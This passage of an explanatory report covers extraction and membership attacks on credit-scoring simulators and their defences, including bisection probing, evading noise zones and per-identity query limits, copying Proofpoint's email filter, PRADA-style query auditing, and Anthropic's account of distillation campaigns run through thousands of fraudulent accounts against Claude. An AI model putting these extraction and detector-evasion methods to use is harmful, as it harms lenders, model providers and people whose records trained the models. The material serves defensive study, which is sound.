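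The real reports fell far short of these conditions. heise online's *NextGen Scoring* describes more than 50 different SCHUFA scores, with different weights and factors that affected each other. A single credit card application could change six factors at once. Donors' circumstances were also correlated. Older people have usually had their bank accounts for longer, so a set of real reports may not show whether a person's age or the account's age earns the points. Someone with a simulator could change the person's age and keep the account's age the same.

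A later master's thesis on the same data, summarised in waackph's *MA Social bias in scoring*, found strong evidence that scores rose with age. It found a much weaker advantage for women, which practically vanished in the third version of the scores. The thesis and the journalists' findings both describe people who chose to donate their data, and the journalists stressed that the data were not representative. The findings support claims about patterns among the donors, but they are weak evidence about the weights in the formula.

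After the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, SCHUFA's free reports contained less information and no longer showed several versions of a score. The Open Knowledge Foundation could not use reports issued after that date.

### A simulator small enough to copy by hand

In October 2022, SCHUFA published an anonymous online simulator that asks seven questions and gives one of five results, from "excellent" to "unsatisfactory". According to The Paypers' *Schufa launches score simulator for credit rating transparency* (2022), more than 1,800 combinations of answers are possible. SCHUFA invited users to change individual answers and recalculate.

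One person could copy this tool by hand, without an algorithm. At ten seconds per query, trying all 1,800 possible combinations of form entries would take five hours, and a table of the results would reproduce the simulator with 100% fidelity.

The simulator's small size also limits how much it can reveal about the people in SCHUFA's records. Each result is one of five, so it conveys at most 2.3 bits. All 1,800 results together hold at most about 4,200 bits, or roughly 520 characters of plain text. Repeated queries cannot extract more than this from a fixed table, and most of the information describes how creditworthiness depends on the seven answers.

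A copy of SCHUFA's simulator would be a poor guide to real decisions, because the simulator used only seven of the 17 factors in the bank score it imitated. Two people who gave the same seven answers could have quite different real scores. SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, later conceded that the simulator could not be "completely satisfactory", heise online reports.

### A published score

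SCHUFA replaced its basic score on 17 March 2026 with one that consumers can calculate themselves. The new score adds up points for twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999. SCHUFA says that people and companies now see the same score. Expatica's *Credit score in Germany* lists criteria such as the age of the oldest bank account, the time at the current address and the number of recent applications for credit.

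PwC Legal lists the points SCHUFA assigns for payment problems, the most heavily weighted negative factor. Someone with no recorded problem receives 264 points. Someone who has just resolved one receives 100, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. SCHUFA calculates no score while a problem remains unresolved. Before this table was public, an outsider would have needed many queries about people with different histories to work it out.

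The change weakens the old argument for secrecy, that people would manipulate a formula they knew. People cannot enter a false age for their bank account, because SCHUFA takes it from its own records. They also have to prove their identity to see their result. Publication may have reduced the score's predictive power, because the bureau removed factors that were useful but hard to explain. Andre Muhle, who led the department developing the score, expected newer data to keep the overall quality at the old level, according to heise online. He made this forecast before the launch, and SCHUFA has an interest in a favourable one.

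People can still change their behaviour in response to the formula. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations on complaints from March to May 2026, describes consumers who felt they had to stay with their providers to protect their scores. If enough people keep old accounts open only for the points, account age will predict repayment less well. Bureaus that hide their formulas also fear this behaviour, although it involves no false information.

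Other people complained that their scores fell when the system changed, even though their finances had not. One man with more than 300,000 euros in available funds and no debts received 695 points. A 22-year-old objected to losing points for short contracts and a short history at one address, which are normal at that age. Another person could only correct the record of how long they had lived at their address by paying for an official certificate.

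Several people also said that they could not understand their scores, despite the published points. Some had received only general answers when they asked SCHUFA about their own case. A points table shows how the total is calculated, but not why moving house should lower someone's score or whether the stored date of the move is right. The federation selected especially striking cases from its advice centres and says that they do not show how common the problems are. BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025* reports that more than 900,000 new users had registered with SCHUFA and its partner service bonify by 20 April, so even many complaints could come from a small share of users.

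The published score does not reveal how a particular bank decides, because banks combine it with their own information, as the European bank did with the earlier SCHUFA score. It also reveals little about individual records. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, and if it calculated the points from even a small fraction of them, one person's record would have had almost no effect on any number in the table.

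### The copied email filter

The clearest public case of model extraction from a commercial product in use comes from email security. Proofpoint sells software that scores incoming messages to decide which are spam or malicious. In 2019, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers showed that these scores appeared in the usually hidden headers of delivered emails. They collected the scores, trained a surrogate model on them and used it to learn what made a message score well. According to the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (CVE-2019-20634), an attacker could use the surrogate to write malicious emails that get through.

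The case closely matches the situation Lowd and Meek imagined in 2005, except that the product revealed scores as well as decisions. It also shows that a prober can get scores without an official interface for them. A lender's web page might not display the approval probability but still include it in the data sent to the browser, where anyone with basic technical knowledge could read it.

The comparison with lending is limited because the sender of an email controls almost everything the filter examines, whereas a loan applicant controls a few typed fields and none of the credit file. The sender also loses nothing when an email is rejected and, unlike a loan applicant, is not asked for proof such as a payslip. The catalogue entry shows that an attacker could make a useful copy of the filter, but it doesn't report how closely the copy matched the original. Providers of language models have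 since reported much larger copying campaigns against their own systems.

### Whether anyone has recovered a lender's training data

There is no public case of anyone recovering training data from a live lending simulator. The loan officers learned what would get an applicant approved, and the Student Borrower Protection Center found a difference in price. OpenSCHUFA obtained real personal records, but from people who donated their own, not from a model. Pearce and Landers copied an email filter but did not claim to have recovered the emails used to train it.

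Some of this silence probably reflects low risk, since many public tools apply fixed rules or use only a few weights. An attacker who wants people's financial details may also find it easier to steal a database or trick an employee than to infer the details from thousands of loan quotes.

But the absence of cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because a successful attack would be hard to detect. An attacker would not publish it. The lender would see only ordinary completed forms, if it kept them at all, and the European bank's unused archive shows that keeping them is not enough. Even an honest researcher who inferred that a stranger's record was in the training data could not check the answer without the lender's help.

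A study with volunteers could partly solve this problem. People who had borrowed from the lender, and similar people who had not, could let researchers submit their details and see whether the simulator's answers differed between the two groups. The researchers would still not know which borrowers' records the lender had used for training. They would also need the details from the time of the original application, and the simulator would have to let them type those details in.

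## Tests of coarser answers, added noise and query limits

A lender that wants to keep its simulator public can make each answer less precise, add random errors, or limit how many queries anyone can send. Most of these measures protect either the model or the people in the training data, but not both. Oliynyk and colleagues note that measures taken in advance generally make the service worse for ordinary users too. They add that a defence can succeed without stopping extraction completely if it makes the copy too poor to use.

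### Rounding the score

Tramèr and colleagues repeated their attacks with the scores rounded to between two and five decimal places. For logistic models with several possible outcomes, rounding to four or five places made no difference to the copies. Rounding to two or three places made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies trained on decisions alone.

Rounding does little to protect a logistic model because the displayed number still changes at a known probability. If the fictional lender shows whole percentages, the display for an applicant with a debt of 10 and three years in the job changes from 52% to 53% at an income of 40, where the true probability is 52.5%. Bisection finds that income in about ten queries and tells the prober that z is 0.1 at that point. Four such searches recover the three weights and the constant. Rounding raises the number of queries from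 four to about 40, but the prober still learns the scale of the score, which yes-or-no answers would hide.

Rounding protects decision trees more, because the attack on them uses the confidence score to tell one leaf from another, and rounding makes more leaves look alike. Against two of the trees that Tramèr and colleagues tested, the attack kept working until the scores were rounded to two decimals. For the other trees that predicted a category, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack. Rounding the score did not protect trees that predict a number, since the prediction itself identifies the leaf. A lender could also round its quoted interest rates, but customers need those to be exact.

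Rounding to whole percentages can also protect past borrowers. It will nearly always hide the tiny effect of one typical record on a large logistic model, but it would not hide the lone defaulter in the overgrown tree.

### Refusing blanks and hiding scores

Refusing incomplete forms makes a decision tree harder to copy but doesn't protect its training data. For seven of the eight public trees, the attack would need between 1.5 (for German Credit) and 4.3 times as many queries. For the eighth, a tree about steak preferences, the attack without blanks used slightly fewer queries but produced a worse copy. The refusal gives a logistic model almost no protection, because the prober can type zeros instead. It would also turn away customers who don't have every figure to hand.

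Hiding the score altogether is a stronger measure. In the experiments described earlier, it multiplied the average number of queries needed by 20 to 50 for logistic models with two outcomes, depending on the attack, and by 100 for those with several. Even so, the slower attack on two-outcome models needs only about 2,050 queries, or little more than half an hour at one per second. Hiding the score protects decision trees most, because the usual attack on them relies on it.

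Hiding scores does little to protect past borrowers if the model has memorised their records, because membership inference then works about as well from decisions alone as from scores. The lender would protect them better by fixing the memorisation.

### Random answers near the boundary

Most attacks that use only decisions send many queries close to the decision boundary. In *BDPL*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) proposed giving random answers to any query near the boundary and correct answers to all others.

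1. It changes each field in turn by a fixed amount, up and down, and runs the model on every changed version. If any change flips the decision, the application lies in the sensitive zone.
2. Outside the zone, it returns the true decision. Inside the zone, it returns the wrong decision with a fixed probability.
3. It stores the answer and returns the same one if anybody submits the same application again. A prober therefore cannot repeat a query and take the majority answer.

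The probability of a wrong answer depends on a setting called ε:

probability of a wrong answer = 1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

At ε = 0.01 it is 46%, close to a coin toss, and at ε = 0.64 it is 22%. The smaller ε is, the less two answers reveal about whether the true decisions behind them were the same.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on logistic models and small neural networks trained on the Adult and mushroom data. With ε at 0.01 and the widest zone they tried, the copies' fidelity on applications inside the zone fell by up to 12 percentage points. The width of the zone mattered more than ε. The noise made little difference until the attacker had sent about 5,000 queries, many more than it takes to copy a simple scorecard.

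According to the paper, an attacker cannot locate the boundary more precisely than the zone allows, however many queries they send. This claim rests on a guarantee that covers only two answers at a time, but an attacker who knows about the noise can combine many. In the widest setting, the zone extends one-sixteenth of a field's range on either side of the boundary. The fictional lender's form accepts incomes up to 100,000 euros, so that distance is 6,250 euros. An applicant who enters a debt of 10 and three years in the job needs an income of 38,000 euros, so answers are nearly random between 31,750 and 44,250 euros.

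The prober can find the boundary by locating the edges of the noise around it. Above 44,250 euros, ten slightly different incomes all produce approvals. Just below it, ten approvals in a row would happen about once in 500 tries. The prober finds the lower edge in the same way, and the boundary lies exactly halfway between the two. Copying the whole model this way takes about 600 queries instead of 30. A later paper, *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020), likewise objects that fidelity in the original experiments could approach 90% when the attacker sent many queries.

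This protection can mislead borderline applicants. Someone with an income of 40,000 euros, whom the lender would approve, has a 46% chance of seeing a refusal and may never apply. Someone with 33,000 euros has the same chance of seeing an approval and may apply in vain. More than 80% of answers stayed correct in three of the four tests, but the share was lower for the logistic model trained on Adult. These figures apparently describe the attacker's queries, which cluster near the boundary, so ordinary customers might see fewer wrong answers. But the wrong answers go to the applicants who most need a simulator, since people far from the boundary can often guess the result.

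Lenders can also add noise to explanations, with mixed results. Oksuz and colleagues describe one test in which slightly altering the explanations changed the copies' accuracy by less than 0.7 percentage points. In another, noisy counterfactuals were little more useful to an attacker than none, though they kept some of their value as advice. Adding noise to one output does not protect another. When a method disguised the scores of image classifiers but left the explanations unchanged, attackers who used the explanations still ranked members of the training data above non-members at least 87% of the time.

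### Noise during training

In its basic form, differential privacy means that replacing one person's record with another changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1, a result with a 10% probability could have at most a 27% probability after the replacement. This ε concerns the protection of people's records, whereas the ε in the previous method concerned the lender's decisions.

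Suppose the fictional lender wants to publish the average income of 10,000 borrowers and caps each income at 100,000 euros. Replacing one borrower can then change the average by at most 10 euros. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 25 euros makes one person's effect hard to detect and keeps the average useful. With only 100 borrowers, one person could change the average by 1,000 euros, and the same protection would need a standard deviation of 2,500 euros.

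Differentially private training applies this idea to a model. It adjusts the model's weights in many small steps, and at each step it caps the influence of every record and adds random noise to the total. The finished model is slightly less accurate, but no single record can affect it much. This guarantee covers any later use of the model, including unlimited queries, so a lender that relies on differential privacy to protect its past borrowers doesn't need to limit queries for that purpose.

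The guarantee does not limit copying of the model. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a useless learning method that ignores the training data and sets every weight to zero. It is perfectly private, and an attacker can copy the result immediately. Similarly, if private training gave the fictional lender a weight of 0.048 on income instead of 0.05, a prober with score access would recover 0.048 in the usual four queries. The copy would reveal as little about individual borrowers as the original. Oksuz and colleagues add that private training does not protect a new applicant whose explanation report leaks, because that applicant's record was never in the training data.

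The protection reduces accuracy. Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) measured the loss on 33 tabular datasets in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*. They compared private logistic regression and a private neural network with PrivTab, their own general-purpose model for tables. PrivTab condenses the training records into a noisy summary and makes all its predictions from that summary.

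A number called μ sets the strength of the privacy, and a smaller μ means more noise. The second column below, which follows from the definition of μ, shows how often the best possible attacker could tell whether the training data contained a given person's record or someone else's in its place. Guessing would be right half the time. The other columns show how much worse each private model was than ordinary logistic regression at ranking cases. They give the drop, in percentage points, in how often a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.

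| μ | Best possible attack | Private logistic regression | Private neural network | PrivTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | −12.5 | −19.2 | −12.2 |
| 0.1 | 52% | −9.3 | −14.8 | −7.7 |
| 0.2 | 54% | −6.6 | −9.5 | −4.7 |
| 0.4 | 58% | −4.7 | −5.1 | −2.6 |
| 0.8 | 66% | −3.4 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| 1.6 | 79% | −2.4 | +0.1 | −0.9 |

The limits in the second column apply to every borrower, including unusual ones whom tests of average risk can miss. At μ = 0.4, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members has at most a 0.36% chance of correctly flagging any given member.

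Within these averages, the effect of noise differed greatly between small and large datasets. On German Credit, with 1,000 customers, PrivTab ranked cases correctly 73.3% of the time with the least noise and 58.4% with the most. On the HELOC home-equity data, with about 10,500 applications, the figures were 78.6% and 76.5%. On the credit-card default data, with 30,000 customers, they were 75.1% and 74.3%. A bank with hundreds of thousands of loans could probably use strong protection with little loss, whereas a small lender might lose much of its model's value.

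A model can rank applicants well and still give them the wrong probabilities, which matters to a lender that uses those probabilities to set prices. Alrawajfeh and colleagues also measured log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most. At μ = 0.4, the log loss of private logistic regression was about 2.5 times that of the ordinary version, while PrivTab's was 28% higher.

Poor settings can also make privately trained models less accurate. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) trained models on a bank's marketing data and got 82% accuracy without privacy. At ε = 1, accuracy was 83%, 80% or 74%, depending only on how tightly the training capped each record's influence. If a lender tries many settings on its customers' records and keeps the best one, each trial leaks a little information, so the lender has to include every trial in the total privacy loss.

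Alrawajfeh and colleagues used maternal health records to test the strongest kind of membership attack on two tabular foundation models without privacy protection. For the most exposed records, the attack was right nearly 100% of the time against these models, but much closer to 50% against PrivTab. A lender that supplies past loans to such a model for each prediction therefore has more reason to accept the loss of accuracy than a lender that uses a small scorecard.

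The main benchmark assumed that the averages used to scale the data were already public, but a real lender would have to protect those too. PrivTab also assumes one row per person, so someone with three loans in the data would have weaker protection than the table suggests.

### Ten queries a day

A query limit protects the model if extraction takes more queries than the prober can send. Suppose a lender allows each identity ten queries a day. The table applies this limit to attacks described earlier.

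| Model and type of answer | Queries | One identity | 100 identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard with 12 inputs, exact scores | 13 | 2 days | 1 day |
| The same scorecard, decisions only | about 120 | 12 days | 1 day |
| German Credit tree, scores, blanks allowed | 1,150 | 115 days | 2 days |
| The same tree, blanks refused | 1,722 | 173 days | 2 days |
| Small neural network, decisions only | 108,200 | 30 years | 109 days |

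A query limit strict enough to protect a scorecard that displays exact scores would be too strict for customers to tolerate. For the other models, the limit works better when combined with coarser answers, because an attacker then needs more queries and the limit spreads them over more time. Hiding the scorecard's scores adds about 107 queries, which would add two minutes to an attack without a limit and ten days to an attack with one.

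A prober with a hundred identities can get around most of the protection that a per-identity query limit provides. Copying the German Credit tree in two days takes 58 identities. If each is just an email address that costs ten cents to set up, the attack costs 5.80 euros. If the lender verifies identities and a false one costs 50 euros, the attack costs 2,900 euros. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on the identity check. An anonymous simulator can count queries only by browser or network address, which a prober can change at almost no cost.

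A lender could instead cap total queries across all users, but a prober could then use up the day's allowance and shut out real customers. Even a limit of ten inconveniences honest users. Someone comparing four loan amounts over five repayment periods needs 20 queries, and British rules require overdraft tools to let people try several amounts in one sitting.

The same limit protects past borrowers unevenly. In a membership attack that submits 10,000 altered copies of one person's record, an attacker with a single identity would need almost three years. The limit would not slow the attacks that need only one query or one piece of advice. Oksuz and colleagues make a similar point about copying the model, noting that an attacker who uses counterfactuals may need so few queries that they look like an ordinary customer.

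### Charges and puzzles

If a lender charges for queries, a prober can still make as many as they are willing to pay for. In 2016, 1,000 queries on BigML cost between 10 cents and 5 dollars, so copying the German Credit tree would have cost at most $5.75. To make copying it cost 10,000 euros, a lender would have to charge about 8.70 euros per query, and a customer comparing 20 combinations would pay 174 euros. Charges may suit a firm that sells predictions to other companies, but they would defeat the purpose of a public simulator.

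*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes making the user's computer solve a puzzle before the user sees an answer. The computer must try numbers until a standard calculation produces a result that starts with a certain number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, while the service can check a solution in one step.

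The service sets the difficulty of each user's puzzles by estimating how much their queries have revealed. It trains up to 250 separate models on different parts of its data and runs every query through all of them. If the models agree, the answer reveals little about any one training record, and the puzzle stays easy. Answers reveal more when the models disagree, and the puzzles get harder as the estimated total for a user rises above that of an ordinary user.

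The table shows the time that queries took for a model that recognises handwritten digits.

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Without puzzles | With puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds |
| Attacker with realistic images | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Attacker with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours |
| Attacker with artificial images | 2 million | 4 hours | 77 hours |

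The puzzles hardly slowed the attacker with realistic images, who also obtained the most accurate copy, at 99.5%. In lending, that attacker could be a rival bank with its own customer records. Someone who needs only 13 queries would probably finish before the puzzles became hard. The method also has to recognise users to add up their totals. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately to stop people spreading queries over several accounts, but did not test this.

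All the experiments used images. On a loan form, the models would disagree most about borderline and unusual applicants, so a self-employed person with an old phone might wait longest for an answer. But unlike noise, the puzzles leave every answer correct.

### What lenders must disclose

The law limits how vague a lender's answers can be by giving refused applicants a right to some explanation. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations entitle them to the specific main reasons, though the official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. If the refusal relied on a credit score, the lender must generally also disclose the score and the main factors behind it. US law requires reasons in words, which help someone probing the model very little, but does not require the lender to state what income would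 have been enough.

European law may require more. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the SCHUFA case that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A bureau in that position must give people meaningful information about the logic involved and cannot simply refer them to the lender. The February 2025 ruling, which suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had used that firm's automated assessment to refuse a customer a contract for 10 euros a month.

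That second ruling also limits secrecy by requiring the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, also lets consumers ask for a clear explanation when a lender assesses them automatically.

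These duties mainly concern people who have actually applied or been assessed by a company, so an anonymous simulator can provide less explanation than a refusal letter. Someone probing the model has to make a real application to get the fuller explanation, which takes longer and usually requires proof of identity. This is a much stronger barrier than a daily limit on a web form. However, it would not protect a linear model if the letter described the nearest approved application exactly, because one such letter could reveal the whole boundary.

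The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires them to have appropriate cybersecurity, including measures against attacks on confidentiality where relevant. It does not prescribe rounding, added noise or query limits. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

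### A separate simulator or a published scorecard

Instead of protecting the real model, a lender can build a simpler one for the public. This works only if the simple version really contains less information, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose the fictional lender's public tool asks only for income and debt. To avoid misleading anyone, it says "yes" if the lender would approve the applicant whatever their time in the job, "no" if the lender would refuse them regardless, and "it depends" otherwise. If the application form accepts up to ten years, the tool has two thresholds:

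"yes" from an income of 30 + 2 × debt

"no" below an income of 2 × debt − 10

A prober can learn from either threshold that each extra unit of debt requires two more units of income. The thresholds are 40 units apart, so a prober who guesses that the missing field is time in the job can divide by ten years and conclude that each year is worth four units of income. The prober then has the whole boundary, even though the tool has no input for time in the job.

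The lender could prevent this by widening the middle category and rounding both thresholds to broad bands, but more customers would be told "it depends". It could also assume three years in the job for everyone, but any error that misleads the prober also misleads customers whose circumstances differ from the assumption. For example, a customer with a debt of 20 and ten years in the job would see a required income of 58 instead of the true 30.

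The separate simulator is better for past borrowers, as long as the lender's staff write its rules by hand instead of fitting them to customer records.

Publishing the scorecard, as SCHUFA has done, removes the need to protect the model with rounding, noise near the boundary and query limits, and customers get exact answers. This works well when the lender can check the scorecard's inputs, but less well if the lender's advantage over competitors lies in the weights. The lender can still protect past borrowers by calculating the points with differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about a single borrower from the table, however long they study it.

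## Tests of query auditing, and what providers report from practice

Rounding, noise and query limits affect every customer. With query auditing, the lender examines the record of queries and acts only against people who seem to be probing the model. It might block them, slow them down or check their next application more closely. Ordinary customers are unaffected as long as the lender can tell them apart from probers.

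### Refusals that give the answer away

Researchers first studied this problem in statistical databases, which answer questions about groups while keeping individual records secret. Someone who learns the total income of ten borrowers, and then the total for nine of them, can subtract to find the tenth person's income, even though neither total reveals it alone. An auditor for such a database records past queries and refuses any new one that, combined with them, would reveal a record.

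Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable Auditing*, showed that refusing a query can reveal the record the refusal was meant to protect. Suppose a user asks for the highest debt among Anna, Ben and Carla, and the answer is 60,000 euros. The user then asks for the highest debt among Anna and Ben. If the true answer is also 60,000, the auditor can give it, because Carla might owe any amount up to that. If it is lower, the answer would show that Carla owes 60,000, so the auditor refuses. A user who knows this rule can infer from the refusal that Carla owes 60,000.

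Their solution is an auditor that decides without looking at the true answer. It refuses a question if any set of records that fits the earlier answers would make the new answer revealing. In the example, it always refuses the second question, so the user could have predicted the refusal and learns nothing from it. But the auditor also refuses many questions whose true answers would have been harmless.

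A lender's refusals can also reveal its threshold. If the fictional lender refused to answer anyone whose income is within 1,000 euros of the threshold, the threshold would lie in the middle of the refused range, just as it lies in the middle of a zone of random answers. To avoid this, the lender has to base its refusals on what users have already entered and the answers they have seen.

If a linear model displays its score, each score gives the user one equation for the model's weights. The lender could therefore audit queries much as a database does, refusing only the query that would complete the set of equations. In a model that uses debt, income, time in the job, loan amount and repayment period, a customer who varies only the last two can learn only those two weights, however many combinations they try, so the auditor could allow all these queries. In a model with only the first three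 inputs, four queries complete the set, so a customer who corrected their debt, then their income and then their time in the job would be refused an answer to the last correction.

### Testing the distances between queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a detector for models too complex for such calculations. The detector examines how a user's queries relate to each other and ignores what any single query looks like.

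1. For each new query, the service measures the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same user that received the same answer.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards the extreme ones and tests how closely the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
3. If the fit is worse than a threshold chosen in advance, it raises an alarm.

The method relies on the fact that distances between random points in a limited space roughly follow a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between ordinary queries to do the same. Attack programs often place artificial queries at fixed or shrinking distances from earlier ones, which distorts the curve.

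They tested the detector against four attacks on two neural networks, one for handwritten digits and one for traffic signs. Two of the attacks were their own. The others were the line-search method of Tramèr and colleagues and a method by Papernot and colleagues that alters real images step by step. To measure false alarms, they simulated users who each submitted 6,000 images and counted the share of 50-query blocks that set off an alarm. The table shows how many queries each attack made before the detector flagged it.

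| | Digits | Traffic signs, lenient threshold | Traffic signs, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line search | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| Papernot and colleagues | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| New attack with large steps | 130 | Missed | 440 |
| New attack that changes colours | Not tested | 550 | 440 |
| False alarms | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from ordinary or random images to artificial ones. By then, the attacker could already have a useful copy. On the digits, the new attack's copy agreed with the original about 83% of the time before the attacker sent any artificial images. About 100,000 more queries would have raised this to 98%.

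The false-alarm rate of 0.1% leaves out one group of honest users. Juuti and colleagues also simulated a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. These images are very similar to each other but quite different from those of the next sign, so the strict threshold produced many false alarms. The researchers concluded that the detector might not be reliable in every setting. Loan customers probably behave more like the car than like the other simulated users, because they submit their own details several times with small changes.

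An attacker can also weaken the detector by making the traffic look more ordinary. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten extra queries for every useful one. They acknowledge that an attacker with enough accounts can evade the detector, since it examines each user separately. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that the detector misses several later attacks because it relies on attackers mixing images from clearly different sources. The paper calls effective and easily deployed protection against the latest copying attacks an unsolved problem.

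### A bisection in the query log

Suppose someone probing the fictional lender searches for the required income of an applicant with a debt of 10 and three years in the job. The lender's log would contain these ten queries:

| Query | Income entered (euros) | Answer | Distance to nearest earlier query with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | Approved | None |
| 2 | 25,000 | Refused | None |
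| 3 | 37,500 | Refused | 12,500 |
| 4 | 43,750 | Approved | 6,250 |
| 5 | 40,625 | Approved | 3,125 |
| 6 | 39,063 | Approved | 1,562 |
| 7 | 38,281 | Approved | 782 |
| 8 | 37,891 | Refused | 391 |
| 9 | 38,086 | Approved | 195 |
| 10 | 37,988 | Refused | 97 |

Each distance is about half the one before. An ordinary applicant leaves a different record. Someone with an income of 40,000 euros, three years in the job and debts of 2,000 euros might try loans of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 euros. If the lender adds the loan to the existing debt, it approves the first and refuses the other two. The income never changes, and the log contains only one distance to measure, 5,000 euros.

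PRADA could not tell the two records apart, although anyone reading them could. It needs more than 100 distances, and the prober can find the lender's whole boundary with about 30 queries. The lender would need a purpose-built rule, such as an alarm when one user changes the income they enter more than five times in ever smaller steps. The lender would also have to decide how to measure distance when several fields change, for example how many euros of income count as much as a year in the job.

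Such a rule would also catch some honest people, because the log doesn't record why they entered what they did. An employee who wants to know how much overtime would get them a loan might run the same search, though they would probably stop at the nearest thousand euros. A couple might try several incomes while deciding whether to apply together.

### Estimating how much a user has learned

Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, tried to measure directly how much of a decision tree a user has learned. In their first method, the service trains its own copy from the user's queries and answers, as an attacker would. It then checks how well this copy sorts a set of test cases into groups that share the same outcome:

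extraction status = information gain of the user's tree / information gain of the real tree × 100

Information gain measures how much uncertainty about the outcomes the sorting removes. Suppose the lender approves half of the test applicants. Its own tree separates approved from rejected applicants perfectly, which removes one bit of uncertainty. A user's tree that sorts them into two equal groups, each 90% correct, removes 0.53 bits. The extraction status is then 53%, although the copy already gives the right answer for 90% of the applicants. A lender that waited for a status of 90% would raise the alarm far too late.

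The method can also combine the queries of several users who may be colluding. Among 1,000 users there are more than eight trillion possible groups of five, too many for the service to check. Kesarwani and colleagues instead start with the best-informed user and repeatedly add the user whose queries contribute the most information, which requires building about 5,000 trees. This shortcut may miss the best-informed group.

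Their second method needs less storage. For each leaf of the tree, the service records only the lowest and highest value the user has entered in each field, and calculates how much of the leaf lies in the box between them. The applicant who tries three loan sizes scores zero, because only one field changes and the box has no volume. But a user who submits two approved applications near opposite corners of a leaf can appear to know most of it without having checked anything in between. The method also works only for numerical fields, so it would ignore type of housing or employment status.

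Kesarwani and colleagues tested both methods on BigML decision trees, against random queries and the path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues. Juuti and colleagues object that this work did not measure false alarms, which could be common because honest customers may explore large parts of a model. A busy mortgage broker, for example, would soon cover much of any decision tree behind a calculator like Skipton's without trying to copy it.

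Juuti and colleagues also mention a method by Quiring and colleagues that measures how close queries come to the decision boundary. This would suit detecting the bisection described above, but borderline applicants' queries also fall close to the boundary. None of these tests used queries from real loan customers, so the published detection rates are weak evidence of how often a lender would wrongly accuse someone.

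### Proofs about the limits of detection

Better detectors might solve some of these problems, but there is a theoretical limit to what any detector can achieve. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) proved that a learner can extract certain kinds of rule, including decision trees, without revealing what they are trying to learn to an observer who sees every query and answer.

The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard. This is the problem of recovering a hidden string of zeros and ones from many equations about it, some of which are wrong. If every equation were right, ordinary algebra would recover the string, but nobody knows a fast method that works despite the errors.

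Karchmer (2023) applied this result to query auditing in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*. He considered defences that examine the queries, run in reasonable time and let ordinary users through. If a strong version of the same assumption is true, no such defence can prevent every extraction of a model that a moderately sized decision tree can represent.

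The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but doesn't show that auditing will fail at a particular lender. It assumes that ordinary queries follow a simple mathematical distribution, whereas income, debt and age are related in real applications. Queries that look ordinary under that assumption might stand out among a lender's real ones. The theorem also doesn't apply to identity checks, which use information other than the queries, or to a query limit low enough to stop the attack before it finishes.

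A lender might prefer to give suspected probers false answers instead of blocking them. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* shows that if the service randomly changes its answers but is still right more often than wrong, an efficient extraction needs more queries only by a logarithmic factor.

### Campaigns against language models

The largest public record of query auditing in practice comes from companies that sell access to language models. Rivals can use that access to train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Many companies distil their own models, but the main providers forbid competitors from distilling theirs without permission.

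Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying abilities from its model Claude. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax, through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A single network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

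Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Many accounts sent variations of the same request, targeting the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and had coordinated timing. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

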